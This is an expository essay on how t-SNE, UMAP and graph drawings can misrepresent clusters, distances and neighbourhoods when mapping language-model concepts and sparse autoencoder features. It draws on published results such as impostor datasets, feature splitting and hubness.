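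Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, call this property additive invariance and credit Lee and Verleysen with investigating it independently. They measure how clustered a dataset is with the silhouette score. If a is a point's average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A score near 1 means a clear separation and a score of 0 means none. If points are 1 apart within each of two groups and 2 apart between them, the score is 0.5. After we add 100 to the squared distances, the distances become 10.05 and 10.20 and the score drops to 0.015, but the map stays the same.

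Bergam and colleagues prove that for any dataset and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" dataset that has exactly the same possible t-SNE maps but whose silhouette score is that fraction of the original's. They built an impostor from measurements of gene activity in 2,638 cells. Its map was almost impossible to tell apart from the original's, even though its points were all nearly the same distance from one another. A wide gap on a t-SNE map is therefore not evidence of a wide gap in the data.

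The impostor keeps the order of every point's neighbours, so its groups are faint but still present. In high dimensions, even well-separated groups can show only small differences in distance. Take two groups of points with random noise of standard deviation 1 in each of 2,000 coordinates, and put the group centres 20 apart. Typical distances are 63 within a group and 66 between groups, which gives a silhouette score of only 0.05. But along the line between the centres the groups are 20 standard deviations apart, and a simple probe would almost never confuse them. The noise adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE ignores such an addition, a property called additive invariance. This makes t-SNE good at finding such groups, a possible benefit that Bergam and colleagues acknowledge, but it also means the map can't show how strong the groups are.

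Because of the same property, nearly identical datasets can produce completely different maps. If we add a large enough constant to the squared distances in any two datasets and rescale them, the points in both become almost equally spaced. This makes the datasets nearly identical but doesn't change either map. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points at exactly equal distances, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and obtained strikingly different maps.

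Directions in activation space can be almost equally far apart. Random directions in Gemma-2B are so nearly perpendicular that the squared distances between them vary by only about 2%. But Bergam and colleagues chose their small changes to produce particular pictures, and random errors of the same size would be unlikely to form neat clusters.

Li and Mossel prove that when four or more points are exactly the same distance from each other, the best possible t-SNE map puts them all in the same spot. This applies to "cat", "dog", "fish" and "bird" when they are mapped without "animal". Four separate dots on a plane can't all be the same distance apart, but four dots in the same spot have equal affinities.

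### Outliers and added points

Because every point has a total affinity of at least 1/(2n), t-SNE also can't show how remote an outlier is. As an outlier's dot moves away from the rest of the map, its q values shrink while its p values stay the same, so beyond some distance the attraction must exceed the repulsion. Bergam and colleagues prove that no finished t-SNE map with many points can place one dot farther from the others than about 3.3 times the diameter of the rest. (For very small maps, the limit is 3.3 units.) In their experiments the gap seldom exceeded 0.2 diameters.

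In maps of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart, while t-SNE mixed them with ordinary records. If we added an unrelated word such as "molasses" to a t-SNE map of animals, it would probably land at the edge of a group of animals and appear distantly related to them.

A point in the middle of the data can disrupt a t-SNE map more than a remote one can. Bergam and colleagues used t-SNE to map 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and the map showed both clusters clearly. When they added one point at the average position of the others, the clusters disappeared from the map. The PCA plot of the same data hardly changed.

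We can see why from the distances. If n points are all at distance 1 from one another, the squared distance from each to their average is

½ − 1/(2n)

For 400 points, the average is 0.71 away from every point, closer than any other point is. When the average is added to the data, it becomes every point's nearest neighbour and receives much of the affinity that was previously between points in the same cluster. At a perplexity of 1 it receives all of it, so the affinities form a star with the added point at the centre, whether or not the data have clusters.

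Among the five concepts, "animal" has the same role. It is the nearest neighbour of the other four, and we saw its affinity from "cat" rise from 0.34 to 0.81 when the perplexity fell to 2. A researcher could accidentally create this problem by mapping the average of many animal activations alongside the activations themselves.

Bergam and colleagues also tested vectors from RoBERTa, a language model, for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. They added 220 points, each partway between a cluster centre and the average of ten random articles. Although these points look unremarkable, they halved the silhouette score of the articles on the map. Adding 1,100 remote outliers did not degrade the topic clusters.

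In experiments that Bergam and colleagues call preliminary, UMAP shared most of these weaknesses. Its map of the impostor cells looked much like its map of the real ones, though the clusters changed position. It was as unstable as t-SNE for the 200 almost equally spaced points. Adding a single point disrupted the map less than in t-SNE, but adding several could change the shapes of the clusters considerably. UMAP also hid outliers, often deep inside a cluster, whereas t-SNE tended to leave them at the edge.

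UMAP's formula suggests why its invariance is only approximate. It uses distances where t-SNE uses squared distances, and for a large constant c

√(d² + c) ≈ √c + d² / (2√c)

Subtracting the nearest neighbour's distance removes √c, and the adjustable width absorbs the factor 1/(2√c). This leaves differences between squared distances instead of differences between distances. The neighbours keep their order, but most of the weights change somewhat.

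### Proofs that t-SNE recovers real clusters

Other mathematical results are more favourable to t-SNE. Linderman and Steinerberger proved that when clusters are well separated in the data, their diameters on the map shrink exponentially during the early exaggeration phase. They gave only an informal argument that the shrunken clusters stay apart. Arora, Hu and Kothari then proved in 2018 that, under similar conditions, the clusters are separate on the map when this phase ends.

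In *EmbedOR*, Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025) informally describe Arora and colleagues' condition as requiring all distances within a cluster to be close to one typical value and all distances between clusters to be much larger. Clusters that are roughly round and far apart meet this condition, but long or curved ones don't. Saidi and colleagues say they know of no significant theoretical results of this kind for UMAP.

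The proofs also assume that the attraction is multiplied by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of points, whereas ordinary programs use about 12 for any dataset. And they describe the map at the end of early exaggeration, but in Li and Mossel's experiments the finished map looked significantly different.

Even so, t-SNE often succeeds where PCA fails. Li and Mossel mapped ten clusters of 100 points with equally spaced centres. Two principal components can't keep all ten apart, but t-SNE separated them. Concepts could realistically form clusters like these, since a model may well have ten unrelated topics that are all about equally different.

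These proofs don't contradict Bergam and colleagues, because they show only that if the data is clustered, the map will show the clusters. Someone looking at a map has to infer groups in the data from islands on the page, and no theorem supports that inference in general. Coda and colleagues warn that early exaggeration can create false clusters in weakly clustered data if it continues for too long. For the opposite error, Bergam and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yang, Chen and Corander, who found real datasets with clear clusters that t-SNE didn't show even after they tuned its settings.

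### The dispute over single-cell maps

Biology researchers use these maps to sort cells by gene activity, and have argued sharply about them. In 2023, Chari and Pachter's *The specious art of single-cell genomics* argued that t-SNE and UMAP are unreliable tools for exploring data. According to Bergam and colleagues, it gave systematic evidence that the maps heavily distort distances and often misrepresent both neighbourhoods and clusters.

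Lause, Berens and Kobak responded in 2024 with an article subtitled *2d embeddings of single-cell data do make sense*. They accepted that the maps don't preserve distances, but objected to the measures of quality that Chari and Pachter had used. They argued that the maps contain useful biological information when judged by how well neighbours and known cell types stay together.

The two sides thus agree about distances, but disagree about how useful a map is when only its neighbourhoods and groups are correct. Coda and colleagues, who take a position in between, accept that t-SNE and UMAP separate clusters well but think a good map should also preserve the clusters' sizes and relative positions. For maps of concepts, Chari and Pachter's criticism matters most when a caption claims that one group of concepts is closer to a second than to a third. Lause and colleagues' defence is harder to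 apply to these maps, because biologists can compare a map with known cell types, while the concepts inside a model often have no independent labels.

Part of the problem would remain with any drawing method. Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask when a picture can correctly show which points are neighbours. They treat the data as a graph that links each pair of neighbours. In one version, a picture is correct if, for some radius r, all linked points are less than r apart on the page and all unlinked points are at least r apart.

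One of their examples is a star, a hub linked to many points that aren't linked to one another. In the plane, two points within r of the hub are also within r of each other if the angle between them, seen from the hub, is 60 degrees or less. The unlinked points must therefore be more than 60 degrees apart, so at most five fit around the hub. "Animal" and its four neighbours can be drawn correctly in the plane, but a concept with six or more neighbours that aren't neighbours of one another can't be.

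Snoeck and colleagues prove that almost all graphs need far more dimensions under this requirement, at least about n/15 for a graph with n points. That is more than 660 dimensions for a map of 10,000 points. "Almost all" here refers to graphs in which a coin toss decides every link, so that each point has about half of the others as neighbours, and concept vectors don't produce such graphs.

A more relevant result covers random graphs in which every point has the same small number of links, drawn in any kind of space. The number of dimensions needed still grows with the number of points, but slowly. For 10,000 points with 15 neighbours each, the formula guarantees only that more than one dimension is needed. The star is more informative here, because a point's 15 neighbours in such a graph are seldom linked to each other, so a flat picture has to get some of them wrong. The neighbours of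 a real concept are often neighbours of each other too, which makes the task easier. Snoeck and colleagues leave open what share of neighbourhoods a flat map can preserve.

They also find that clear clusters don't generally remove the difficulty. A map can keep each cluster together, as Arora and colleagues' theorem guarantees, but still change which points are neighbours inside it.

### Reading a map

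Giving each point its own width removes differences in density. Suppose the vectors for ten breeds of dog are 0.1 apart and, far away from them, the vectors for ten tools are 1 apart. For the same perplexity, the widths for the tools are ten times as large, so the affinities within both groups are the same. The two groups cover about the same area on the map, although the tools are ten times as far apart in the original data. UMAP has the same effect because McInnes and colleagues designed it to scale distances separately around each point, so that the data look evenly spread. *Uniform Manifold Approximation and Projection (UMAP) and its Variants* (Ghojogh, Ghodsi and Karray, 2021) describes DensMAP, a version meant to preserve density.

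Distances between groups are no more reliable. Coda and colleagues generated ten clusters that were all equally far apart, and t-SNE drew some of them as a ring around the others. A reader could easily mistake the middle clusters for central concepts that connect the rest. If the dots start at random positions, the arrangement of the clusters has no meaning. Starting from the PCA positions may help, but the map then keeps some of PCA's errors. Coda and colleagues propose finding the clusters first, drawing each one separately, and then moving and rotating the drawings to match the distances between clusters as closely as possible.

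White space on a map may not mark a boundary between concepts. Saidi and colleagues cite several studies in which t-SNE or UMAP broke up connected regions, and Bergam and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Im, Verma and Branson that concluded t-SNE usually fails to reveal curves and surfaces. A model's curve for temperature might therefore appear as separate clusters for cold, mild and hot. PCA would also distort the curve, but wouldn't break it. According to *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026), researchers also still don't fully understand whether new samples from the same source give similar maps.

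The most useful information in a t-SNE or UMAP map is which dots are close together. Both methods penalise maps that separate close neighbours, so many dots that are side by side do represent similar vectors. But some side-by-side dots represent dissimilar vectors, because every dot has to be next to something. Li and Mossel prove that if we draw a large number of random high-dimensional points on a page by any method, nearly every dot will be very close to one that represents a distant point. The map alone doesn't show which neighbours represent similar vectors, but calculating the cosine between the original vectors does, and this takes almost no time for a handful of pairs.

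## Maps of thousands of features

Researchers use UMAP and t-SNE to draw all the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) in one picture, because these methods can arrange far more dots than anyone could place by hand. Such a map can include concepts nobody thought to look for. *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), published on a Google website, includes a map with 16,384 dots. Each dot is a feature from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and readers can point at a dot to see its label.

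### From an autoencoder to a map

Training an SAE produces a list of unnamed directions. To name a feature, researchers run text through the model, collect the passages on which the feature fires most strongly, and ask a language model what those passages have in common. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, did this for 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model. They processed 1.7 million sentences and kept the 16 strongest passages for each feature. GPT5-mini then wrote a short description of each feature, and these descriptions appear in an interactive map called Concept Explorer.

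The next step is to reduce the features to two dimensions, for which Hussein and colleagues used UMAP. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes another map of Gemma Scope features, made using UMAP with 15 neighbours, a min_dist of 0.3 and cosine distance.

A clustering program then divides the features into groups, which appear as coloured regions. ConceptViz uses Ward's method, which starts with every feature in its own cluster and keeps merging the two clusters that are cheapest to merge. If two clusters have m and n members and their centres are a distance D apart, merging them adds

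mnD² / (m + n)

to the total squared distance within clusters. Merging two single features that are 1 apart adds ½, while merging two clusters of 100 whose centres are 1 apart adds 50. Ward's method therefore avoids merging large clusters and tends to produce clusters of similar size. The user also chooses how many there are, and ConceptViz offers 10, 30 or 90. Neither the number of regions nor their similar sizes are discoveries about the model.

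Finally, the regions need names. Hussein and colleagues had a language model write them. ConceptViz picks out keywords by giving each word in a cluster's labels the score

(share of the cluster's words) × log(number of clusters / number of clusters that contain the word)

A word that occurs in every cluster, as "references" might, scores zero because log 1 = 0. The keywords therefore distinguish a cluster from the others, but may not describe what most of its features respond to.

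### Earlier maps

The first well-known maps of this kind showed activations, because SAEs were not yet used for this purpose. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter and colleagues (2019) ran a million photographs through InceptionV1, an image classifier, and recorded the activation at one random patch of each. They arranged the million activations with UMAP, laid a grid over the result, and averaged the activations in each square. For each average, they generated an image that would produce a similar activation. The atlas looks like a collage in which fur, animal legs, beaches and fruit blend into one another.

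Carter and colleagues traced paths across the atlas, such as one from water through beaches to rocky cliffs. They warned that the paths were smooth on the page but might not be in the full activation space. UMAP can also put dissimilar activations side by side, and the averaged image for their square would then show a blend that the network never produces. The atlas also can't show a concept that none of the photographs contains.

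In 2023 Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic used SAEs to extract features from a very small language model, a transformer with a single layer. Anthropic's summary of their paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, reports that a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. In 2024 Templeton and others extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. According to Li and colleagues, both groups drew UMAP maps and noticed neighbourhoods of related features.

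Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024) did the same for a much larger open model. Its map has groups of features for cognitive biases, physics, programming and parts of names. Features for formatting markers, and for text that recurs in every chat, lie apart from the rest. Goodfire had removed about 3.5% of the features, some because they could produce harmful output and some because they never fired. The map covers only the features that Goodfire offered to its users, so a topic missing from the map could still be present in the model. Goodfire retired the public interface in February 2026.

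### Directions or descriptions

These maps look alike, but they don't all show the same thing. A program can place a feature by its direction in the model or by a vector made from its label. The label's vector comes from a separate text-embedding model, a network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

| Map | What each point represents | What determines its position |
|---|---|---|
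| Carter and colleagues | an activation, later averaged with its neighbours | the activation |
| Bricken and colleagues, and Anthropic's 2024 map | an SAE feature | its direction |
| Goodfire, Llama 3.3 70B | an SAE feature | probably a vector from the model |
| Hussein and colleagues | an SAE feature | not stated |
| Li, Wen and colleagues | an SAE feature | its label |
| Marcílio-Jr and Eler | an SAE feature | its label |

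Li and colleagues contrast the neighbourhoods in Anthropic's maps with the nearly perpendicular directions in an earlier toy model, which makes sense only if the maps show directions. Goodfire suggests that its map has isolated dots because activations at formatting markers are often very long, so the features for these markers may also be long vectors, far from everything else. This works only if the vectors come from the model, because the length of an activation doesn't affect the wording of a label. The explanation fits small separate clusters better than single isolated dots, because UMAP links every point to its nearest neighbours, however far away they are. Hussein and colleagues label the features before drawing the map, but this order doesn't show which vectors they used.

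ConceptViz and Concept Explorer place two features near each other when a text-embedding model gives their descriptions similar vectors. The layout doesn't use the features' directions inside the language model, so both maps would stay the same if we replaced every direction in the SAE with a random vector and kept the labels. The distances therefore reflect how OpenAI's embedding model arranges English phrases about Gemma's features, or how nomic-embed-text arranges phrases about SmolLM2's.

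When a map places features by their labels, a wrong or incomplete label puts a feature in the wrong place. In an example from Li, Wen and colleagues, a user finds feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics", in a region about the environment. But the feature also fires strongly on "plant" when it means a factory. It seems to respond to the word as much as to vegetation, but the map shows only the labelled meaning.

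Concept Explorer seems to contain a more serious error. In the prompt for GPT5-mini, double angle brackets marked the word on which each feature fired. Some of the resulting descriptions mention the brackets as if they were part of the original text. One refers to interface commands "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". On the map, Marcílio-Jr and Eler point out a group of features for placeholder markers and give the empty brackets as an example. This group may exist partly because of the labelling prompt. The same prompt instructed GPT5-mini to begin every description with "This neuron captures". If those words stayed in the text, they gave all the label vectors a common part unrelated to the features.

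Maps of labels are still a good way to search a long list of features, which is what both systems are for. But they aren't evidence that the model itself stores two topics close together.

### Testing whether regions are real

Even in a map of directions, UMAP or t-SNE may create some of the regions. Li and colleagues tested for regions without using the map. They grouped features by when they fire, grouped them again by direction, and checked whether the two groupings agreed.

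The researchers ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a large text collection, through Gemma-2-2b and recorded which of the roughly 16,000 features in its layer-12 sparse autoencoder (SAE) fired, meaning that their coefficient was above 1. They then counted how often features fired together within blocks of 256 tokens, using at most four blocks per document.

Raw counts would favour features that fire nearly everywhere, so Li and colleagues compared five ways to correct them. The best was the phi coefficient. If n₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features fire, n₀₀ the number in which neither does, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers in which only one does, then

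φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √( (n₁₁ + n₁₀)(n₀₁ + n₀₀)(n₁₁ + n₀₁)(n₁₀ + n₀₀) )

Suppose two unrelated features each fire in 900 of 1,000 blocks. By chance they share about 810 blocks, so φ is 0. Jaccard similarity, another of the five measures, divides the number of shared blocks by the number in which at least one feature fires. It gives this pair 0.82. Two features that each fire in 100 blocks and share 50 are clearly related, with a φ of 0.44, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.33.

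Spectral clustering then grouped the features so that pairs with a high φ mostly stayed together. Li and colleagues call these groups lobes, by analogy with the brain. With two lobes, one was most active on computer code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. Each lobe occupied its own area on a t-SNE map of the directions.

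Li and colleagues tested this agreement in the full space in two ways. First, they clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions and compared the two clusterings using adjusted mutual information, which is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. For the null model, they shuffled the labels of the cosine clusters. Second, they used the classifier mentioned earlier, which predicts a feature's lobe from its direction, with random directions as the null model. The real scores were 954 standard deviations above the null model in the first test and 74 in the second.

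These figures almost rule out chance, but they don't measure how closely the lobes match the geometry, because the standard deviation shrinks as the number of features grows. Suppose both clusterings divide 16,384 features into two equal halves. With shuffled labels, the standard deviation of the adjusted mutual information is about 0.00006, so a score 954 standard deviations above chance is only about 0.06. About 64% of the features would then be in matching halves, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues' clusterings needn't have had two equal halves, so their score may well have been higher, but we can't calculate it from the 954 alone.

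Both null models also remove every connection between firing and direction. Some connection is almost inevitable in an SAE, because an activation that points towards one feature also points towards any feature with a similar direction, so both are more likely to fire. A stricter null model would keep this effect and remove only what the language model has learned. Features with similar directions fired together more often than random pairs in both layer 0 and layer 12, but the difference was smaller in layer 0, which suggests that this effect isn't the whole explanation.

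The tests don't show how many regions there are. Spectral clustering returns as many groups as the user requests, even when the data form a smooth cloud. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five measures, so that division is the best supported. Finer divisions depend more on the method and on the kinds of documents in the Pile.

### The shape of the whole cloud

Li and colleagues also asked whether the directions form an evenly spread, ball-shaped cloud. They found that λₖ, the variance along principal component k, follows a power law:

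λₖ ∝ k^(−s)

In layer 12, s is 0.47, while in layers 0 and 24 it is about 0.25. They compare the shape to a cucumber that narrows from one dimension to the next. The width is the square root of the variance, so in layer 12 the hundredth dimension is still about a third as wide as the first. If the power law held exactly, the first two components would contain only about 8% of the variance of the first hundred, so a flat PCA picture would leave out nearly all the variance.

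The power law was much weaker in the raw activations than in the SAE features, so the features don't simply inherit their shape from the activations. Li and colleagues don't determine the cause. Their separate measurement of clustering is hard to interpret, because they define a quantity that should increase with clustering and describe it as lower in the middle layers, yet conclude that clustering is strongest there.

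### One concept spread over many dots

A feature map has one dot per feature, which suits a concept that has a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues studied how an SAE represents a concept that forms a curve or surface. They distinguished two main outcomes, capture and tiling, and divided tiling into shattering and dilution.

In capture, a small fixed group of features represents every point on a curve. For the circle of weekdays, two perpendicular features are enough, with coefficients 1 + cos(2πk/7) and 1 + sin(2πk/7) for day k. Coefficients can't be negative, so each includes an extra 1, which the SAE's constant then subtracts. Both features fire on every day of the week, and neither stands for a particular day. Their cosine is 0, which gives no reason to put them together on a map.

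In shattering, each feature covers its own part of the curve, and few fire at once. For example, the circle of weekdays could have seven features, each pointing at one day. The features for neighbouring days would then have a cosine of 0.62, and those for Monday and Thursday a cosine of −0.90. By this measure, "Monday" would be less similar to "Thursday" than to an unrelated word such as "molasses", unless all seven features also shared a part that meant "day of the week". The circle could appear on the map as seven scattered dots.

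Dilution is the untidy case. Several features fire at each point, their ranges overlap, and no small group covers the whole curve.

To see which case occurs in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they added features one at a time and measured how much of the curve the features could rebuild. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupied, which indicates dilution. On the curve for years, some features responded to the last digit and fired once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, an account of the same research for a wider audience, describes a feature for cold weather that fires at one end of the temperature curve and a feature for extreme heat that fires at the other. A map of labels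 might put these two features closer together than a map of directions would, because both descriptions are about weather.

The outcome also depends on how many features the SAE can use at a time. Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 known shapes, such as circles and spheres, with four present in each example. The SAE captured the shapes best when it could use about four features. As the limit rose above that, more redundant features fired for each point. The same circle can therefore appear on a map as a few dots or many, depending on the limit the researcher sets.

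Since direction is a poor guide to which features belong together, Bhalla and colleagues regroup them by how they fire. They set sᵢ to 1 if feature i fires and −1 if it doesn't, and fit an Ising model, a formula from the physics of magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ )

The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to fire together, negative if they avoid each other, and zero if neither affects the other once the remaining features are taken into account. With only two features, the coupling is

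J = ¼ log( p₁₁p₀₀ / (p₁₀p₀₁) )

where p₁₁ is the probability that both fire, and so on. If each fires on 10% of tokens, chance would make them fire together on 1%. If they do so on only 0.1%, J is −0.63. This is what we would expect from "Monday" and "Thursday" in a shattered week. The method therefore ignores the sign and groups features with strong couplings of either kind. It then checks whether the strengths of the features in each group really do vary in only a few dimensions.

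Bhalla and colleagues tested five grouping methods on nine features, three each for colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one feature fires given that another does, separated the three concepts most clearly. The cosine between feature directions failed to separate them. On a full SAE, the Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and an unexpected one that tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is. The nine-feature test is small, however, and Bhalla and colleagues describe the Ising method as a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the groups.

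This result doesn't necessarily conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that features that fire together also point in similar directions. Li and colleagues found broad regions, such as code and mathematics, and they counted firing within blocks of 256 tokens. Features for "Monday" and "Thursday" rarely fire on the same token but often fire in the same document, so they could count as firing together by block but not by token.

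Regrouping could also make maps more repeatable. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, the individual features matched poorly, but the shape of each known curve was very similar across the SAEs.

### Feature splitting and the size of a region

The number of dots for a topic also depends on how many features the SAE has. Bricken and colleagues found that a single feature in a small SAE can become several more specific ones in a larger SAE, which they call feature splitting. The blog post *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting* recounts one of their examples, in which an SAE with 512 features had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An SAE with 4,096 features, for the same language model, had three, each for a more specific aspect of base64.

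The model may really have three similar directions, which the small SAE combined, or the larger SAE may create extra features because they reduce its training penalty. Suppose the model has separate directions for "red" and "car", and each active feature adds a penalty of λ. Representing a red car with both features adds 2λ, while a single "red car" feature, pointing halfway between them, adds only λ. If red cars are common in the text, an SAE with spare capacity can lower its total penalty by adding this feature, even if the model never represents "red car" as a single concept. In an update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no clear evidence that its features were the "true features" or that it had found all of them.

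Some splits are less informative than the base64 one. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tested SAEs on a task where a model has to work out who receives something in a sentence. Features that were either on or off split into many smaller ones without a clear interpretation. Another concept affected the model's output but had no clear feature of its own, because slightly stronger concepts overshadowed it. A map would show too many dots for the first kind of concept and none for the second.

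Training also gives more features to topics that are common in the text, because a new feature that reduces the reconstruction error by a given amount on 1% of tokens lowers the SAE's average error ten times as much as one that does so on 0.1%. Hussein and colleagues noticed that many of Gemma Scope's features concern programming, and attributed this to the training data. UMAP evens out differences in density, so a topic with more features also covers more of the page.

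The area of a region is a poor guide to how much the model relies on that topic, because a single feature can have a large effect on an answer, while a large region may consist of features that draw fine distinctions and rarely matter. On their t-SNE map, Li and colleagues sized each dot in proportion to how often its feature fires, so readers can at least tell regions of common features from regions of rare ones.

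## Graphs drawn from similarity and from firing together

A concept graph joins related concepts with lines, so readers don't have to guess from closeness which ones are related, as they do on a feature map. The lines also remove a limit of flat maps. By closeness alone, a hub can have at most five neighbours that aren't neighbours of one another, but lines can join it to fifty, forming a star. Someone still has to choose the rule for joining pairs, and that choice can create or remove a star.

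### Rules for similarity lines

The simplest rule joins every pair of concepts whose cosine similarity is above a threshold. A sensible threshold depends on how much the vectors have in common. Among the demographic identities discussed earlier, the least similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.73, so a threshold of 0.6 would join every pair.

The nearest-neighbour rule draws an arrow from each concept to the k concepts closest to it. It needs no threshold, but every concept has k arrows leaving it even if nothing is close to it, so "molasses" would get arrows to animals if the map had nothing closer. An arrow may also have no arrow back, because the concept closest to "molasses" may have k others closer to it. A stricter version draws a line between two concepts only if each is among the other's k closest, so no concept has more than k lines.

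A minimum spanning tree connects all the concepts with lines of the smallest possible total length. A program can build it by going through the pairs from closest to farthest and joining each pair unless the new line would close a loop. For n concepts, the tree has n − 1 lines. Because it can't contain a loop, it shows a circle of the seven days of the week as a chain, with one link missing.

In the five-concept example, the graph depends heavily on the rule used to draw it. The cosine was 0.707 between "animal" and each of "cat", "dog", "fish" and "bird", and 0.5 between any two of those four.

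| Rule | Lines drawn |
|---|---|
| cosine above 0.8 | none |
| cosine above 0.6 | "animal" to each of the other four |
| cosine above 0.4 | all ten pairs |
| any positive threshold after subtracting the mean | none |
| one nearest neighbour | an arrow from each of the other four to "animal", and one from "animal" to any of them |
| one nearest neighbour, mutual | a single line, from "animal" to any of the others |
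| minimum spanning tree | "animal" to each of the other four |

Subtracting the mean made all the cosines negative, so a graph with any positive threshold has no lines. But "animal" is still the closest concept to each of the other four, with a cosine of −0.15, compared with −0.30 between those four. The nearest-neighbour arrows and the spanning tree stay the same.

If we leave out "animal", the remaining four concepts are all equally far apart, so all 16 possible spanning trees have the same total length. Twelve are chains, and four are stars, one centered on each animal. If a program returns the star around "fish", that doesn't show that "fish" is more central than the other animals.

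Many popular star-shaped graphs come from an even simpler procedure. Someone picks a word, looks up its nearest neighbours and draws a line from the word to each of them. Whichever word they pick becomes the centre of the star. If they start from "cat", for example, the drawing has "cat" in the middle, joined to its four nearest neighbours, "animal", "dog", "fish" and "bird".

### Where the nodes go

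These rules determine the lines between nodes but not where the nodes go. Most graph drawings use a force-directed layout, which treats each line as a spring and makes all nodes repel one another. In a common version, any two nodes a distance d apart repel each other with force L²/d, and a line between them pulls them together with force d²/L, where L is a spacing set by the program. The nodes start at arbitrary positions and move until the forces balance.

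Two joined nodes on their own settle at a distance of L. In a star with m evenly spaced spokes, the outer nodes also push one another away from the hub, and each line has length

L · ((m + 1)/2)^(1/3)

Each of the four lines around "animal" is 1.36L long, and each line in a star with twenty spokes is about 2.2L long. The lines get longer as the hub gains neighbours, even if every similarity stays the same. Some programs pull more similar pairs together more strongly, but crowding still affects the line lengths.

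At a threshold of 0.4, all ten pairs have springs, and the five nodes settle into a regular pentagon. "Animal" moves from the centre to a corner, although its vector hasn't changed. Two groups with no line between them only repel each other, so the width of the gap has no meaning. The drawing reliably shows only which nodes have lines between them and how many lines each node has.

### Hubs that come from high dimensions

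A node can also have many lines as a side effect of geometry. In *Hubs in Space*, Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010) studied how often each point in a dataset appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average is always k, but a few points, called hubs, can appear on a great many neighbour lists while others appear on none. This tendency is called hubness.

Some points are among the nearest neighbours of many more points than others are. Skewness measures how uneven these counts are. It is zero when the counts are symmetric around their average and grows as a few become very large. For 10,000 random points from a bell curve, with five neighbours each, the skewness was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.06 in twenty and 19.2 in a hundred. Because these points are random, the hubs in a graph that links them to their nearest neighbours don't represent anything.

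Hubs tend to be points near the mean of the data. If we put the mean at zero, the squared distance from a point x to a possible neighbour a is

‖x − a‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖a‖² − 2 x·a

For a given x, the first term is the same for every candidate, and the last term depends on the pair. The middle term is the candidate's squared distance from the mean, so a candidate close to the mean has an advantage on every list. For bell-curve data in many dimensions, this term accounts for about a third of the variation on each list.

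That is enough to produce large hubs. Among 10,000 such points, about 13 have a squared distance from the mean at least three standard deviations below average. If each point's list contains its ten nearest neighbours, a point exactly three standard deviations below average should appear on 400 to 500 lists, while a typical point appears on about one. This doesn't happen in three dimensions, because 10,000 points fill the space so densely that each has close neighbours wherever it lies.

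Radovanović and colleagues note one exception. Bell-curve data centred on zero showed no such hubs with cosine distance, because cosine ignores length and so removes the advantage of lying near the mean. They don't expect the same of practical data. They also write that hubness doesn't occur in graphs that join every pair of points closer than a fixed distance. Such graphs don't use neighbour lists, but a central point can still collect lines in them. We saw that when many points are all 1 apart, their average is 0.71 away from each of them, so a distance limit of 0.8 joins the average to every point and joins none of the points to each other.

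### Hubs in language models

In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs in five language models with about seven billion parameters each. In one test they took the rows of the unembedding matrix, one vector per token, and listed each token's ten nearest neighbours. On average a token appears on ten lists. For each model, the table gives the number of lists that include the largest hub, which is the token listed most often.

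| Model | Euclidean distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 7,010 | 480 |
| OLMo | 16,758 | 153 |
| OPT | 49,567 | 17,868 |
| Mistral | 15,492 | 5,908 |
| Llama | 75,630 | 9,633 |

With Euclidean distance, nearly all of OPT's roughly 50,000 tokens had the same hub as a close neighbour. The hubs were mostly junk, including a padding marker and a filler entry called "madeupword0000" in OPT, and odd runs of punctuation and line breaks from code in Llama. A token's rank as a hub was unrelated to how often it occurs in text. Using cosine instead reduced the hub problem in every model and nearly eliminated it in OLMo.

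Nielsen and colleagues also compared the activations at the end of 50,000 short text fragments. The hubs here were smaller, but they too appeared on the lists of fragments with unrelated meanings. Pythia had none of these hubs after 512 training steps, but the finished model had 404 on one set of texts. The activations had the same number of coordinates throughout training, so high dimension alone doesn't guarantee hubs. Radovanović and colleagues link hubness to intrinsic dimension, the number of dimensions the data occupy, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates.

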